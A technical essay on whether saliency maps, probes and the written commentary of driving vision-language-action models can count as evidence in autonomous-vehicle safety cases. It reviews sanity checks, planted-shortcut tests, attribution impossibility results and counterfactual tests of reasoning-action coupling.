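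This is close to how companies already use explanations. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey by Bhatt and colleagues, which found that companies often use them only for internal troubleshooting. Burton gives the example of using heatmaps to analyse why particular inputs failed.

### Why a strange map counts for more

The invented figures from the braking example support giving more weight to a strange map than to a sensible one. A sensible map appears 90% of the time if the system relies on the pedestrian and 60% of the time if it doesn't, so seeing one raises the odds of reliance by a factor of 1.5. The corresponding rates for a strange map are 10% and 40%, so seeing one lowers the odds by a factor of 4.

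Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want every item of evidence to discriminate in this way between a claim and its negation. One measure they discuss, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where e is the evidence and c the claim. It runs from −1 to 1, and worthless evidence scores 0. The sensible map scores 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2 and the strange one −0.3 / 0.5 = −0.6.

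Strange maps are not always stronger evidence than sensible ones. Suppose a method gives a sensible map at rate a when the network relies on the pedestrian and at rate b when it does not, with a larger than b. A strange map is the stronger evidence only if b(1 − b) is greater than a(1 − a), that is, if b is nearer to one half than a is. This holds when a is 90% and b is 60%. But a stricter method might give a sensible map 60% of the time when the network relies on the pedestrian and only 10% of the time when it does not. Its sensible maps would favour reliance by a factor of 6, while its strange maps would count against reliance by a factor of only 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25. Ignoring that method's sensible maps would discard the stronger evidence. The leads-only position therefore depends on a factual belief that current methods often produce sensible maps for networks that work in the wrong way.

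### Defeaters and the removal of doubt

Safety-case theory allows for evidence that mainly raises doubts. In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein argue that confidence in a claim should grow as engineers identify and remove reasons to doubt it, called defeaters. They distinguish three types of defeater, using the argument "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird".

| Defeater | What it attacks | Tweety | The claim about yielding |
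|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Tweety is a penguin | The car failed to yield to a person with an umbrella |
| Undermining | The evidence | Tweety is a bat | The 3,000 approaches used an earlier version of the network |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Tweety is too young to fly | Every crossing in the tests had painted stripes |

A strange saliency map usually suggests an undercutting defeater. The 3,000 test passes are still correct, but they no longer support the conclusion that the car will yield where the paint has worn off.

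Goodenough and colleagues write confidence as i|n, read "i out of n", where n is the number of doubts identified and i the number removed. In their example, they remove four of the six doubts about whether the markings on a medical device's keypad are clear, giving 4|6. On this view, a successful result counts only once somebody knows which doubt it removes. A sensible map does little to remove the doubt that the car brakes for the stripes, because a car that did so would still produce a sensible map 60% of the time. A test at an unpainted crossing can remove that doubt, because a car that relied on the stripes would nearly always fail it.

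*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that counting doubts does not define how much confidence rises with each one removed, so a score of 4|6, with four of the six doubts removed, could leave two trivial doubts or two fatal ones. Under the stricter rule in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), a doubt that nobody has investigated leaves the claim it targets unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the safety case. Engineers then refute the doubt and keep the record as commentary, confirm it and change the system or the argument, or accept it as a residual risk if it is small enough.

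### When the method is at fault

Under that strict rule, one strange map could stall a safety case, which seems excessive if the map is strange only because the method is bad. If the method garbles 30% of its maps regardless of what the network is doing, strange maps appear 37% of the time when the network relies on the pedestrian and 58% of the time when it does not. The factor against reliance then falls from 4 to about 1.6, and a strange map lowers confidence in reliance from 50% to 39% rather than to 20%.

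A false lead takes time to check but does not make the car less safe, since engineers can rule it out with a follow-up test. False leads can still take up a lot of time. Among 5,000 maps from a network that relies on pedestrians every time, the original method would produce 500 strange ones and the garbled method 1,850. Engineers who chase hundreds of false alarms will start to ignore them. Worse, a developer who never computes a map has no doubts to record, so a strict rule about open doubts gives developers a reason not to compute maps.

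Part of the solution is to set a higher standard for raising a doubt. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, want every challenge to come with a rationale and a scope. "This map looks odd" has neither, but "the car brakes for stripes and ignores people at zebra crossings in rain" has a scope, and one batch of tests could answer it for hundreds of maps. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends addressing the most significant doubts first. Gohar and colleagues also want a record of the challenges that engineers reject. For explanations, engineers could use the share of strange maps that tests dismiss to judge how much attention the next one deserves.

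### What the rule throws away

Ignoring sensible maps does waste information. If the engineer starts at 50% confidence, three-quarters of the maps will be sensible and raise confidence to 60%, while a quarter will be strange and lower it to 20%, so the average stays at 50%. An engineer who updates only on the strange maps will end up more doubtful than the evidence warrants. Small gains also compound, so ten independent sensible maps, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would have a combined ratio of about 58 and raise confidence from 50% to 98%.

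But the ten maps would not be independent, because they come from one method applied to one network. If the method tends to trace human outlines, all ten will look sensible and the last nine will add almost nothing. Developers also choose which maps to submit, and some could even train a network to produce reassuring ones. A strange map in a developer's own file is more credible than a sensible one, because the developer has no motive to invent it. Since developers may leave strange maps out, the leads-only rule works best when the assessor can see every map or compute new ones.

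As a compromise, developers might propose leaving explanation maps out of the safety case but testing a scene less when its map looks sensible. The maps would then serve as undisclosed evidence, because developers would be using an explanation instead of a test to settle a doubt about the system.

### The questions in dispute

Most of the disagreement comes down to matters of fact, and the answers to the earlier questions limit what the later ones can establish.

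1. Do saliency maps and probes show what a driving network uses? If they do not, they cannot support a claim, and a strange map is no better as a lead than a scene picked at random.
2. Does a model's driving commentary match what the car does? The supporters' hope of questioning a model that gives reasons depends on it.
3. Do explanations predict driving failures? A faithful explanation could still be useless for telling a car that yields from one that does not.
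4. Can explanations of single scenes support a claim about the whole ODD? Anyone who cites them as evidence needs this to be true, whereas a lead needs only one scene.
5. Do explanations lead engineers to hazardous conditions that they would otherwise miss? If ordinary testing finds the same conditions as cheaply, excluding explanations loses nothing.
6. Can engineers and assessors spot a wrong explanation, including one that a developer has manipulated?
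7. After a crash, can an explanation help to establish the cause, when investigators have one event and cannot repeat it on the road?
8. What do the standards ask for, and what do assessors accept in practice?

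## Whether saliency maps and probes show what a driving network uses

A saliency map or a probe read-out is evidence about a network only if it would look different for a network that worked differently. Researchers began testing saliency maps for this in 2018, on networks that classify photographs, and some popular methods failed. Driving networks have had fewer tests, and those tests are easier to pass. Some saliency maps for driving networks mark regions that affect the steering, while others mark many regions that don't. For at least one driving model, rerunning with a different random seed changes the ranking of objects.

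### Computing a map for a steering output

Suppose a network, like PilotNet, takes one camera image and outputs a single steering number u, the inverse of the turning radius. For a curve with a radius of 100 metres, u = 0.01.

A gradient-based map scores each pixel by how fast u would change if the pixel became slightly brighter:

E(x) = ∂u(x) / ∂x

Here x is the image written as a list of pixel values, and E(x) has one entry for each value. The software runs the network on the image, then computes every slope in one backward pass from u through the layers to the pixels, using the chain rule. A colour pixel has three values and so three slopes. A common choice is to keep the largest absolute slope for each pixel, rescale the results to run from 0 to 1 and overlay them on the photograph.

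A slope describes only a tiny change. If a kerb is so clear that dimming it slightly makes no difference to u, its pixels score near zero, even though u would change a lot if the kerb vanished. A method called Integrated Gradients addresses this by adding up the slopes along a series of images that fade from a baseline b, typically black, to the real image:

IG(x) = (x − b) × ∫₀¹ [∂u/∂x at b + α(x − b)] dα

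An occlusion map, which needs no slopes, is made by greying out one patch of the image at a time, as in the braking example, and scoring each patch by the change in u. With invented figures, if u is 0.010 for the full image and 0.004 with the kerb covered, the kerb's patch scores 0.006. An image of 80 by 160 pixels, cut into 8-pixel squares, takes 200 reruns. The scores depend on what covers the patch, because a grey square on the road is itself an unusual input for a driving network. Covering one patch at a time also misses redundant cues. If the network can steer by either lane line alone, covering one of them changes u little, and both lines score low.

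An attention map comes from a layer inside the network. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built such a layer into a steering network. Its convolutional layers turn an 80 by 160 image into a grid of 10 by 20 cells, each holding 64 numbers. A small sub-network scores each cell from those numbers and a memory of earlier frames. A softmax function then turns the 200 scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the network multiplies each cell by its weight before computing the steering. The map is the grid of weights, enlarged eight times, blurred and laid over the photograph. A large weight means that a cell's contents went forward at high strength, but the later layers may still not use them.

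Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) used another method to compute saliency maps for PilotNet. It averages the activations in each convolutional layer, enlarges the top layer's average to the size of the one below, multiplies the two, and repeats this down to the image. The calculation does not use the three fully connected layers that turn image features into a steering command, so replacing their weights with random numbers would not change the map.

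### Random weights and random labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. The researchers computed maps for a trained image classifier, then replaced its weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the maps at each stage. Random weights destroy what the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change. They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network has learned nothing useful for classifying new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

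"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports tests on Inception v3, a large classifier of everyday photographs, and on small networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the layers, failed because it produced nearly the same picture however much of the network was randomised. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps, failed in the same way.

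Integrated Gradients fell in between. The signs of its scores became random almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained recognisable after they had randomised several blocks. People usually look at maps without signs, so they could easily mistake a map from a broken network for one from a working network.

A simple edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures much like some saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues show why with a network that has a single convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the units around it are switched on. That pattern is constant across a plain surface and changes at an edge, so edges stand out whatever the network is for. A pedestrian against a pale road has a strong outline. If a saliency method behaves like an edge detector, the red patch over the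 person would appear whether the network brakes for people, brakes for stripes or has random weights, so the patch would have a likelihood ratio of 1 for distinguishing these networks.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agreed that a good method should be sensitive to the network's weights but objected to ranking methods by this test. The test usually measures similarity with SSIM, which contains a term proportional to the covariance between the two maps. Two maps of pure noise have no covariance, so they count as very different and the method that produced them scores very well. Plain gradients are noisy, which partly explains why they do so well.

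Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when a researcher randomises only the network's top layers. The lower layers still ignore whatever they ignored before, such as a smooth lake surface, so a correct map leaves it blank both times. In an occlusion test, they covered image regions in order of their saliency scores and tracked the classifier's confidence. Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients.

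| Method | Adebayo and colleagues, 2018 | Later findings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Noise helps it to pass; weaker in the occlusion test |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outlines stay | Passes if the comparison keeps the signs |
| Guided Backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Stronger in the occlusion test; passes when tested on images with two objects |

For a safety case, I would put more weight on the failures than on the passes, since even noise passes. The occlusion result does not change this. A method that outlines objects will do well when the classifier depends on the object in the photograph, because the outline happens to be in the right place. But an assessor needs to distinguish two networks that both detect stripes and pedestrians in their lower layers and differ only in whether the stripes or the pedestrians trigger the brakes. That difference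 may lie entirely in the upper layers, and a map that ignores those layers can't show it.

The test is still in use. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it to supplement other measures in evaluating a new family of methods. One of these methods, SplitLRP, gave nearly identical maps before and after the researchers randomised the last three layers of a classifier, with similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists a 2024 variant that averages the results over noisy copies of the input to make them more stable.

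A method can also pass on one network and fail on another. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied four gradient-based methods to three detectors of everyday objects and compared 15 detections by eye. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1 and the two versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5. Guided Backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that detector has no ReLUs, the units on which the method's special rule acts, so the method reduces to the plain gradient. The sample is small, but it is still sound to conclude that a developer can't cite somebody else's sanity check, because each result applies only to the method and network tested.

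### Changing the image and measuring the steering

Randomisation shows whether a map depends on the network at all. To find out whether the marked regions affect the driving, an engineer has to change them and see what the network does.

In 2017, Bojarski and colleagues tested PilotNet's saliency maps by shifting parts of the input image. They took the regions above a threshold in the map, widened them by 30 pixels, and slid only those regions sideways. Across 200 images, the median steering command changed almost as much as when they slid the whole image. Sliding only the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the map marked most of what mattered for steering on a typical image. However, a median gives little information about the worst images, and the 30-pixel margin may have included much that the map had not marked. PilotNet also outputs only steering commands.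 In one published example, the map highlights lane lines and the bases of cars but ignores a crosswalk line. That is reasonable for a network that only steers, but it gives an engineer no evidence about what a network that also controls braking would use.

Kim and Canny tested the attention map in the same year, using about 16 hours of driving video. Their program grouped the areas of high attention into blobs, blacked out each blob in turn, and kept only those whose removal affected the steering prediction. On two datasets, 62% and 58% of the blobs had no such effect, so reading the raw attention maps as a list of what the network steered by would have been wrong for more than half the entries. The filtered map is better, but the filter is an occlusion test that removes one blob at a time, so it can discard a blob that matters only in combination with another.

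Recent work covers planners that take several cameras and output a whole path. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, look for a set of image regions S that is both sufficient and necessary for the planned path ŷ. They score it as

F(S) = −λ₁ ‖ŷ(only S) − ŷ‖ + λ₂ ‖ŷ(all but S) − ŷ‖

so a good set reproduces the path when a program blanks out everything else, and changes the path when the program blanks out the set. They compared their search with RISE, which uses random masks, and with EAGLE, a fuller and much slower search, on 1,000 street scenes and three planners. One of their measures, insertion, restores regions to a blank image in order of importance and tracks how well the plan recovers. On the planner BridgeAD, RISE scored 0.652, their method 0.769 and EAGLE 0.813. (They use the maps to predict planning errors, which is a separate question.)

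These insertion scores may favor EAGLE and Yang and colleagues' method, because both search for regions that do well when kept or removed, and insertion grades them on keeping regions. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a high insertion score shows only that the kept pixels are enough to produce the output along one particular sequence of masked images. The methods are also slow. On the planner UniAD, Yang and colleagues' method, the fastest of the three, takes about 1,270 seconds per scene, so one machine would need about 73 days to produce 5,000 maps.

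Some checks rest on much less evidence. *SPHINX* (2026) reports masking the hottest regions in a 13-frame steering sequence, with random masking as a control that left the steering essentially unchanged, and describes the outcome as strong evidence that its heatmaps are faithful. Because the frames all come from one sequence, they are closer to one observation than to thirteen. *TuringPAI* (2026) compares Integrated Gradients maps for two versions of a driving model in two representative scenes. In one scene, the more efficient version's map also highlights the area around a vulnerable road user at the front left, which the paper says "may indicate an additional visual cue". Testing this would require removing the person from the scene and rerunning the model.

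Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, used an image editor to erase people and other objects one at a time from 210 city scenes, filling the gaps with plausible background instead of grey squares. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 planned a path for each of the 3,062 edited images, and the researchers measured the average distance between the paths before and after the edit. The averages by type of object look sensible. Removing a red traffic light moved the path by 0.76 metres, and removing a green one moved it by 0.23 metres.

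The results for individual objects are much less reassuring. Panda and colleagues ran everything three times with different random seeds, and only 39.7% of the objects ranked among the three most important in a scene stayed in the top three. In one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. In another, a pedestrian who had already finished crossing outranked one who was stepping into the car's path.

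Alpamayo 1 may really respond to odd things, in which case the method has found a problem worth testing. Or the rankings may be mostly noise, because the model samples its paths at random and the average path would shift a little even with no edit. An engineer could tell which by running the model repeatedly on the unedited image and counting only the edits that shift the path by more than the usual variation. The set-up was also unusual for the model, since the researchers blanked out every camera except the front one and supplied a single still image. In either case, one ranking from one run gives an assessor very little evidence.

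### Planting a shortcut

In all of these tests, nobody knew beforehand what the networks relied on, so nobody could count the maps that were wrong. A ground-truth test solves this by training a network so that the researchers already know what it relies on.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. One network learned to name the shape, and another the digit. The maps highlighted the right object and looked different from those of a random network. Plain backpropagation passed, and so did Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test. The paper concludes that the outcome of a randomisation test depends on the task. This is encouraging for saliency maps, but the objects in these images were separate, which makes them easier to tell apart than a pedestrian and the crossing stripes beside or beneath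 them.

For the claim about yielding, a developer could take the recorded drives and change the training targets so that the car brakes at every painted crossing, occupied or empty, and never at an unpainted one. Before computing any maps, the developer has to check that the network learned this shortcut, meaning that it brakes at an empty painted crossing and drives on when a person stands at an unpainted one. If it didn't, a map that marks the person might be correct.

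The developer then computes maps for the doctored network and for one that brakes for people, and counts how many of each network's maps look sensible. In an invented example, the red patch falls on the pedestrian in 900 of 1,000 maps from the sound network and 600 of 1,000 from the doctored one. These rates of 90% and 60% give the earlier likelihood ratio of 1.5, but the developer would now have measured them instead of assuming them. If only 50 of the doctored network's maps had the patch on the pedestrian, the ratio would be 18, and a sensible map would be strong evidence that a network brakes for people.

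Even a thousand maps from one network with a planted shortcut are weak evidence of how well the method will work on another, because they all share that network's quirks. The developer needs to test several networks. If a method exposes the shortcut in all of 20 separately trained networks, the developer can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 14% of such cases. Getting that figure below 1% would take about 300 networks. Most companies could not train 300 full-sized driving models, so they would have to retrain just part of the model or use smaller copies, and then argue that the result carries over.

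Planting a shortcut also tests an explanation method only on shortcuts that somebody has thought of. A method that reliably exposes reliance on planted stripes may still miss reliance on a shadow that falls across the road at the same hour in every recording.

### Scores that fit opposite behaviour

Methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients, have some mathematical limits that better engineering won't remove. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the real image and its output for a baseline. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sum of its scores for each.

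Suppose a network's only input is the contrast c of the pedestrian against the background, with a baseline of 0 and a real value of 0.6. Networks A and B both plan no braking at 0 and braking of 3 m/s² at 0.6, so by completeness the method must give the pedestrian a score of 3 for both. But A's braking rises steadily with contrast and reaches 3.5 m/s² at 0.7, while B's peaks at 4 m/s² at 0.5 and falls to 2 m/s² at 0.7. If the person steps into slightly better light and the contrast rises, A brakes harder and B brakes less. The scores are the same because they depend only on the braking at 0 and 0.6, not on how braking changes near 0.6.

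Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). For any score φ and any local behaviour g, there is a model f for which every complete and linear method gives

Φ(f, μ, x)ⱼ = φ, while f(x′) = g(x′ⱼ) whenever |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| ≤ δⱼ

Here Φ is the method, μ the reference data, xⱼ the feature and δⱼ the size of the neighbourhood. So a score of 3 is compatible with braking that rises, falls or stays flat as the pedestrian's appearance changes, and using the score alone to tell which is no better than guessing.

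The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a misleading network exists, not that training tends to produce one, and it assumes the developer lacks the information that measuring error rates on planted shortcuts would provide. It also doesn't cover every method. Plain gradients, for example, aren't complete. For A and B they give the correct local slopes, 5 and −10, but a slope doesn't show what would happen if the pedestrian disappeared. An occlusion score measures the effect of one removal directly. Both methods correctly answer a narrow question, but their results can mislead when somebody uses them to answer a broader one.

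*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a related result for much simpler functions. Even with a single group of correlated features, scores for individual features fail, but group scores can succeed. Neighbouring pixels on one pedestrian are highly correlated, so this supports scoring whole objects, as Panda and colleagues do.

The choices inside each method also explain why methods disagree. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction, as cited in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). Sarpong and Commey trace such disagreements to five choices that users rarely see: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference for comparison, the path from that reference to the input, the neighbourhood that counts as local, and the quantity that the method distributes backward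 through the layers.

The choice of baseline can strongly affect how a pedestrian scores. Integrated Gradients multiplies each slope by the difference between the pixel and its baseline. If the baseline is black and the pedestrian wears black at night, that difference is close to zero, so the pedestrian scores close to zero even if the network brakes because of the pedestrian. With a white baseline, the multipliers would be much larger. Sarpong and Commey think it is usually ill-posed to ask which map is correct. An assessor can still ask which choices the developer made, and whether they were made before or after looking at the maps.

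### Probes and the gap between present and used

Probes have a different weakness, which came up in the braking example. They can detect information that the network does not use. A camera image shows the colour of every parked car, and a network that compresses the image only moderately will keep much of that information in its middle layers. A probe can find it there, but the later layers may ignore all of it.

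Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, studied a planner that receives the front camera image, the car's recent motion, and a route instruction (straight, left or right). They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the planner's activations using a few features from a large dictionary, and grouped features that tend to be active together. The groups identified the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy, although the researchers had not used the instruction to form them.

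The instruction was one of the network's inputs, so that figure is unsurprising. Changing the features was more informative. The researchers edited photographs to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and recorded which features responded. They then increased those features directly, without editing the image, and measured the planned braking. The braking changed in the expected direction 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that some features respond to the image without having a clear corresponding effect on braking.

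Information can also affect the path without showing up where the probe is applied. Panda and colleagues examined the point between Alpamayo 1's language model and the part that generates the path. They sorted the object removals by whether the change in activations there was above the median, and whether the change in the path's accuracy was.

| | Path accuracy changed more than the median | Path accuracy changed less |
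|---|---|---|
| Handover changed more than the median | 33.0% | 16.9% |
| Handover changed less | 16.9% | 33.1% |

If the two were unrelated, each cell would hold 25%. The handover carries information about the outcome, but roughly a third of the removals are in the mismatched cells. A probe at that point would have raised false alarms for some of them and missed others.

A developer can check a probe's result by training the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. If it reads the distance to a pedestrian equally well there, its accuracy comes from the image and the probe, not from anything the network learned. Training the probe on shuffled labels shows how much it can memorise. The most direct control is to alter the activations along the direction the probe reads, rerun the network and see whether the planned path changes, then repeat the test with a change of equal size in a random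 direction. Without the random change for comparison, a changed path might mean only that the network reacts badly to any disturbance.

Gagvani and colleagues used controls of this kind to test another of their claims, that the features help to choose better paths. A small add-on that read the features cut the planner's path error by 3.44%. The same add-on reading raw activations gave 80% of that reduction, and one with a randomly initialised encoder, trained for the task, cut the error by 2.86%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the features.

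Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) provide a good model for such controls in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, although they study stated facts rather than probes. They gave a planner facts about the scene, such as the free distance ahead, and tested whether each fact was right, whether it changed the driving, and whether the change helped. Two learned components that took the facts as input showed no detectable benefit. An explicit rule that rejected paths contradicting the facts raised the score on a set of hard scenes by 2.4 points. To test whether the content of the facts caused this gain, they replaced the facts with those from another scene, and separately altered the same frames without using any facts. The rule with the original facts scored 3.5 points higher than with the shuffled facts, but only 2.0 points higher than the altered frames, a margin that could be chance. With perfectly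 accurate facts from maps and annotations, this second margin was 3.6 points and statistically clear.

### What a validation record would have to contain

Before an assessor accepts a saliency map as support for a claim, the developer should be able to produce a record of how the method behaves on this network. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind a map. A safety case needs those assumptions reported, and it also needs test results. The table lists the minimum evidence that would be reasonable for the claim that the car yields because of the people at a crossing.

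| Item | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| Version and output | The exact network and software, and the output explained: planned speed or path, not steering alone |
| Settings | Baseline, fill for covered patches, patch size, treatment of signs and colour scale, all fixed before anyone looked at the maps |
| Dependence on the network | How much the maps change when the developer randomises each layer of this network |
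| Effect on driving | Change in the planned path after removing the marked region, compared with removing random regions of the same size |
| Error rates | Share of sensible-looking maps from networks with a planted shortcut and from networks without one |
| Repeatability | Agreement between random seeds, and with at least one method that makes different choices |
| Selection | Every map computed, including the strange ones, and the rule for choosing those in the file |

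For a probe, the controls with untrained networks, shuffled labels and altered activations take the place of the third and fourth rows.

The error rates matter most, because a saliency map has no likelihood ratio without them, but they are also the hardest to obtain. Bojarski, Kim and Canny, Yang, and Panda and their colleagues all studied networks without knowing what those networks actually relied on, so their results don't show how often a network that works the wrong way produces a sensible map. A developer who wants to cite a map today would have to measure that rate first.

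A saliency map needs less validation if it only suggests where to look. If an engineer will test the unpainted crossing anyway, it is enough that the method passes the randomisation check and that the regions it marks affect the path. The first few rows of the table are still worth filling in, because if the method works like an edge detector, the engineer will end up investigating whatever has the sharpest outline.

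The record can also become outdated, because error rates measured on one release may not hold for the next. A developer who updates the software every month would have to repeat the measurements each time or show that the rates changed little across past releases.

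## Whether a model's driving commentary matches what it does

If a car's driving commentary reads "slow to yield to the pedestrian", anyone with the log can check whether the car slowed. Checking whether the pedestrian was the reason is harder, because an engineer has to change the text or the scene and see how the path responds. Several groups did this in 2026, and their results for NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 seem to contradict each other.

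### How text can reach the planned path

A VLA usually writes its commentary before its path, but the path need not depend on the text. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, a language decoder writes the reasoning and a separate action decoder generates the path (*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, 2026). The action decoder in the Alpamayo models reads both the language model's stored activations for the text and features of the camera images, so it could compute the whole path from the images without using the text.

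Other designs connect the commentary and the driving differently. AutoVLA, a research model, writes its text and then generates codes for short movements as if they were further words, so each code can depend on everything before it. ORION, another research model, answers questions in text about what the scene looks like, which objects matter, and what the car should do. A planner then works from an internal summary of the questions and answers. In OmniDrive, the path planner does not receive the written reasoning.

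In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues called an explanation introspective if it is faithful, and a rationalisation if it only justifies the action afterwards. In their survey of 171 papers, *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Tang, Zhang and colleagues consider the main weakness of reasoning in language to be its weak link to action. They see rationalisation as the central risk when commentary only describes the scene, because a separate planner may have produced the action.

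### Good text and good driving without a link

Developers usually grade commentary against reference answers and paths against recorded drives. A model can do well on both without using the commentary to choose its path. Suppose that 30 of 100 scenes contain a pedestrian about to cross, and that the model's image features capture all 30. In those scenes, the language model writes "slow" and the path generator slows the car, each working directly from the image features. The commentary and the driving are always correct and always agree, but deleting the commentary would leave all 100 paths unchanged.

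*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about which objects in a street scene affect the car, and separately measured the error in their planned paths. The correlation between the two scores was about −0.1. UniDrive-VLA had the smallest path error, 0.68 metres on average, but came seventh on the questions. Among these models, doing well on one measure didn't predict doing well on the other. But the correlation is between models, so it can't show whether any one model's text influences its own path.

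Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained versions of the same language model with and without particular inputs. They built about 50,000 training examples from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives. For each example, they gave GPT-4.1 the human driver's actual path and had it write reasoning to explain that path, so the training text consisted of rationalisations. The scores below come from simulated driving over three seconds.

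| What the model received and wrote | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Images, the car's motion and route; wrote commentary | 92.38 |
| Images, motion and route; no commentary | 92.60 |
| Motion and route only; no images, no commentary | 92.54 |
| Images only; wrote commentary | 79.19 |

Song and colleagues propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which holds that current training produces reasoning as a by-product and that models plan the path mainly from shortcuts in data on the car's own motion and route. The table supports this less strongly than it appears to, because a model without cameras scored as well as one with them. The test therefore could not detect any benefit from seeing the road, let alone from reasoning about it. A car's current speed and direction predict most of what it will do over the next three seconds.

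Their tests on a single trained model are more convincing. They mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, and left the images unchanged. In every output they inspected, the text still supported the original direction while the path went the other way. In another test, they replaced the driving decision in the text with an incompatible one from another scene, and the score fell only from 92.38 to 92.17. However, the score can stay the same when the path changes if both paths are acceptable, a problem that measuring the path itself avoids.

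### Editing the text and measuring the path

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Gabriel Manalu and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea edited the commentary of four models while keeping the images fixed. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, swapped in a decision from another scene, had a language model rewrite the decision, or negated it with a template. A rewrite might exchange "left" and "right" in "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side."

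A network may react to any change of wording, so the researchers also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning. For an edit T in scene s, they computed

Δ(s) = D(path after T, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path)

where D is the average distance between matching points on two paths. A positive Δ means that the edit moved the path more than rewording did. To give each model a scale, they also measured how far its path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average in metres.

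| Model | Text deleted | Filler | Swapped decision | Rewritten decision | Negated decision | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

ORION and AutoVLA responded more to whether they had proper text than to what it meant. Changing the decision in ORION's text had no more effect than paraphrasing it. By contrast, deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text made almost no difference, but each of the three changes of meaning moved the path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did.

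Manalu and colleagues regard this as weak coupling. The percentage is hard to interpret, because blanking every camera is a drastic change and the average doesn't show how the effect is distributed. A car travelling at 10 m/s would cover 64 metres over Alpamayo's 6.4-second horizon at constant speed, but only 25 if it braked to a halt at 2 m/s², a difference of 39 metres. Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's decision moved the endpoint by an average of 2.1 metres beyond the effect of paraphrasing. That average could mean that every path shifted a little, or that about one path in nineteen changed completely to match a false instruction while the rest stayed the same. The second possibility is much more dangerous, and a safety engineer would need the full distribution to rule it out.

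The researchers also compared unedited text with the path that followed it. When Alpamayo 1.5's text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would give. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202. This agreement doesn't show that AutoVLA's text controls its path, because swapping in another scene's decision moved the path only 0.012 metres more than a paraphrase did on that dataset. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input, so an instruction to turn left could produce both the words and the turn.

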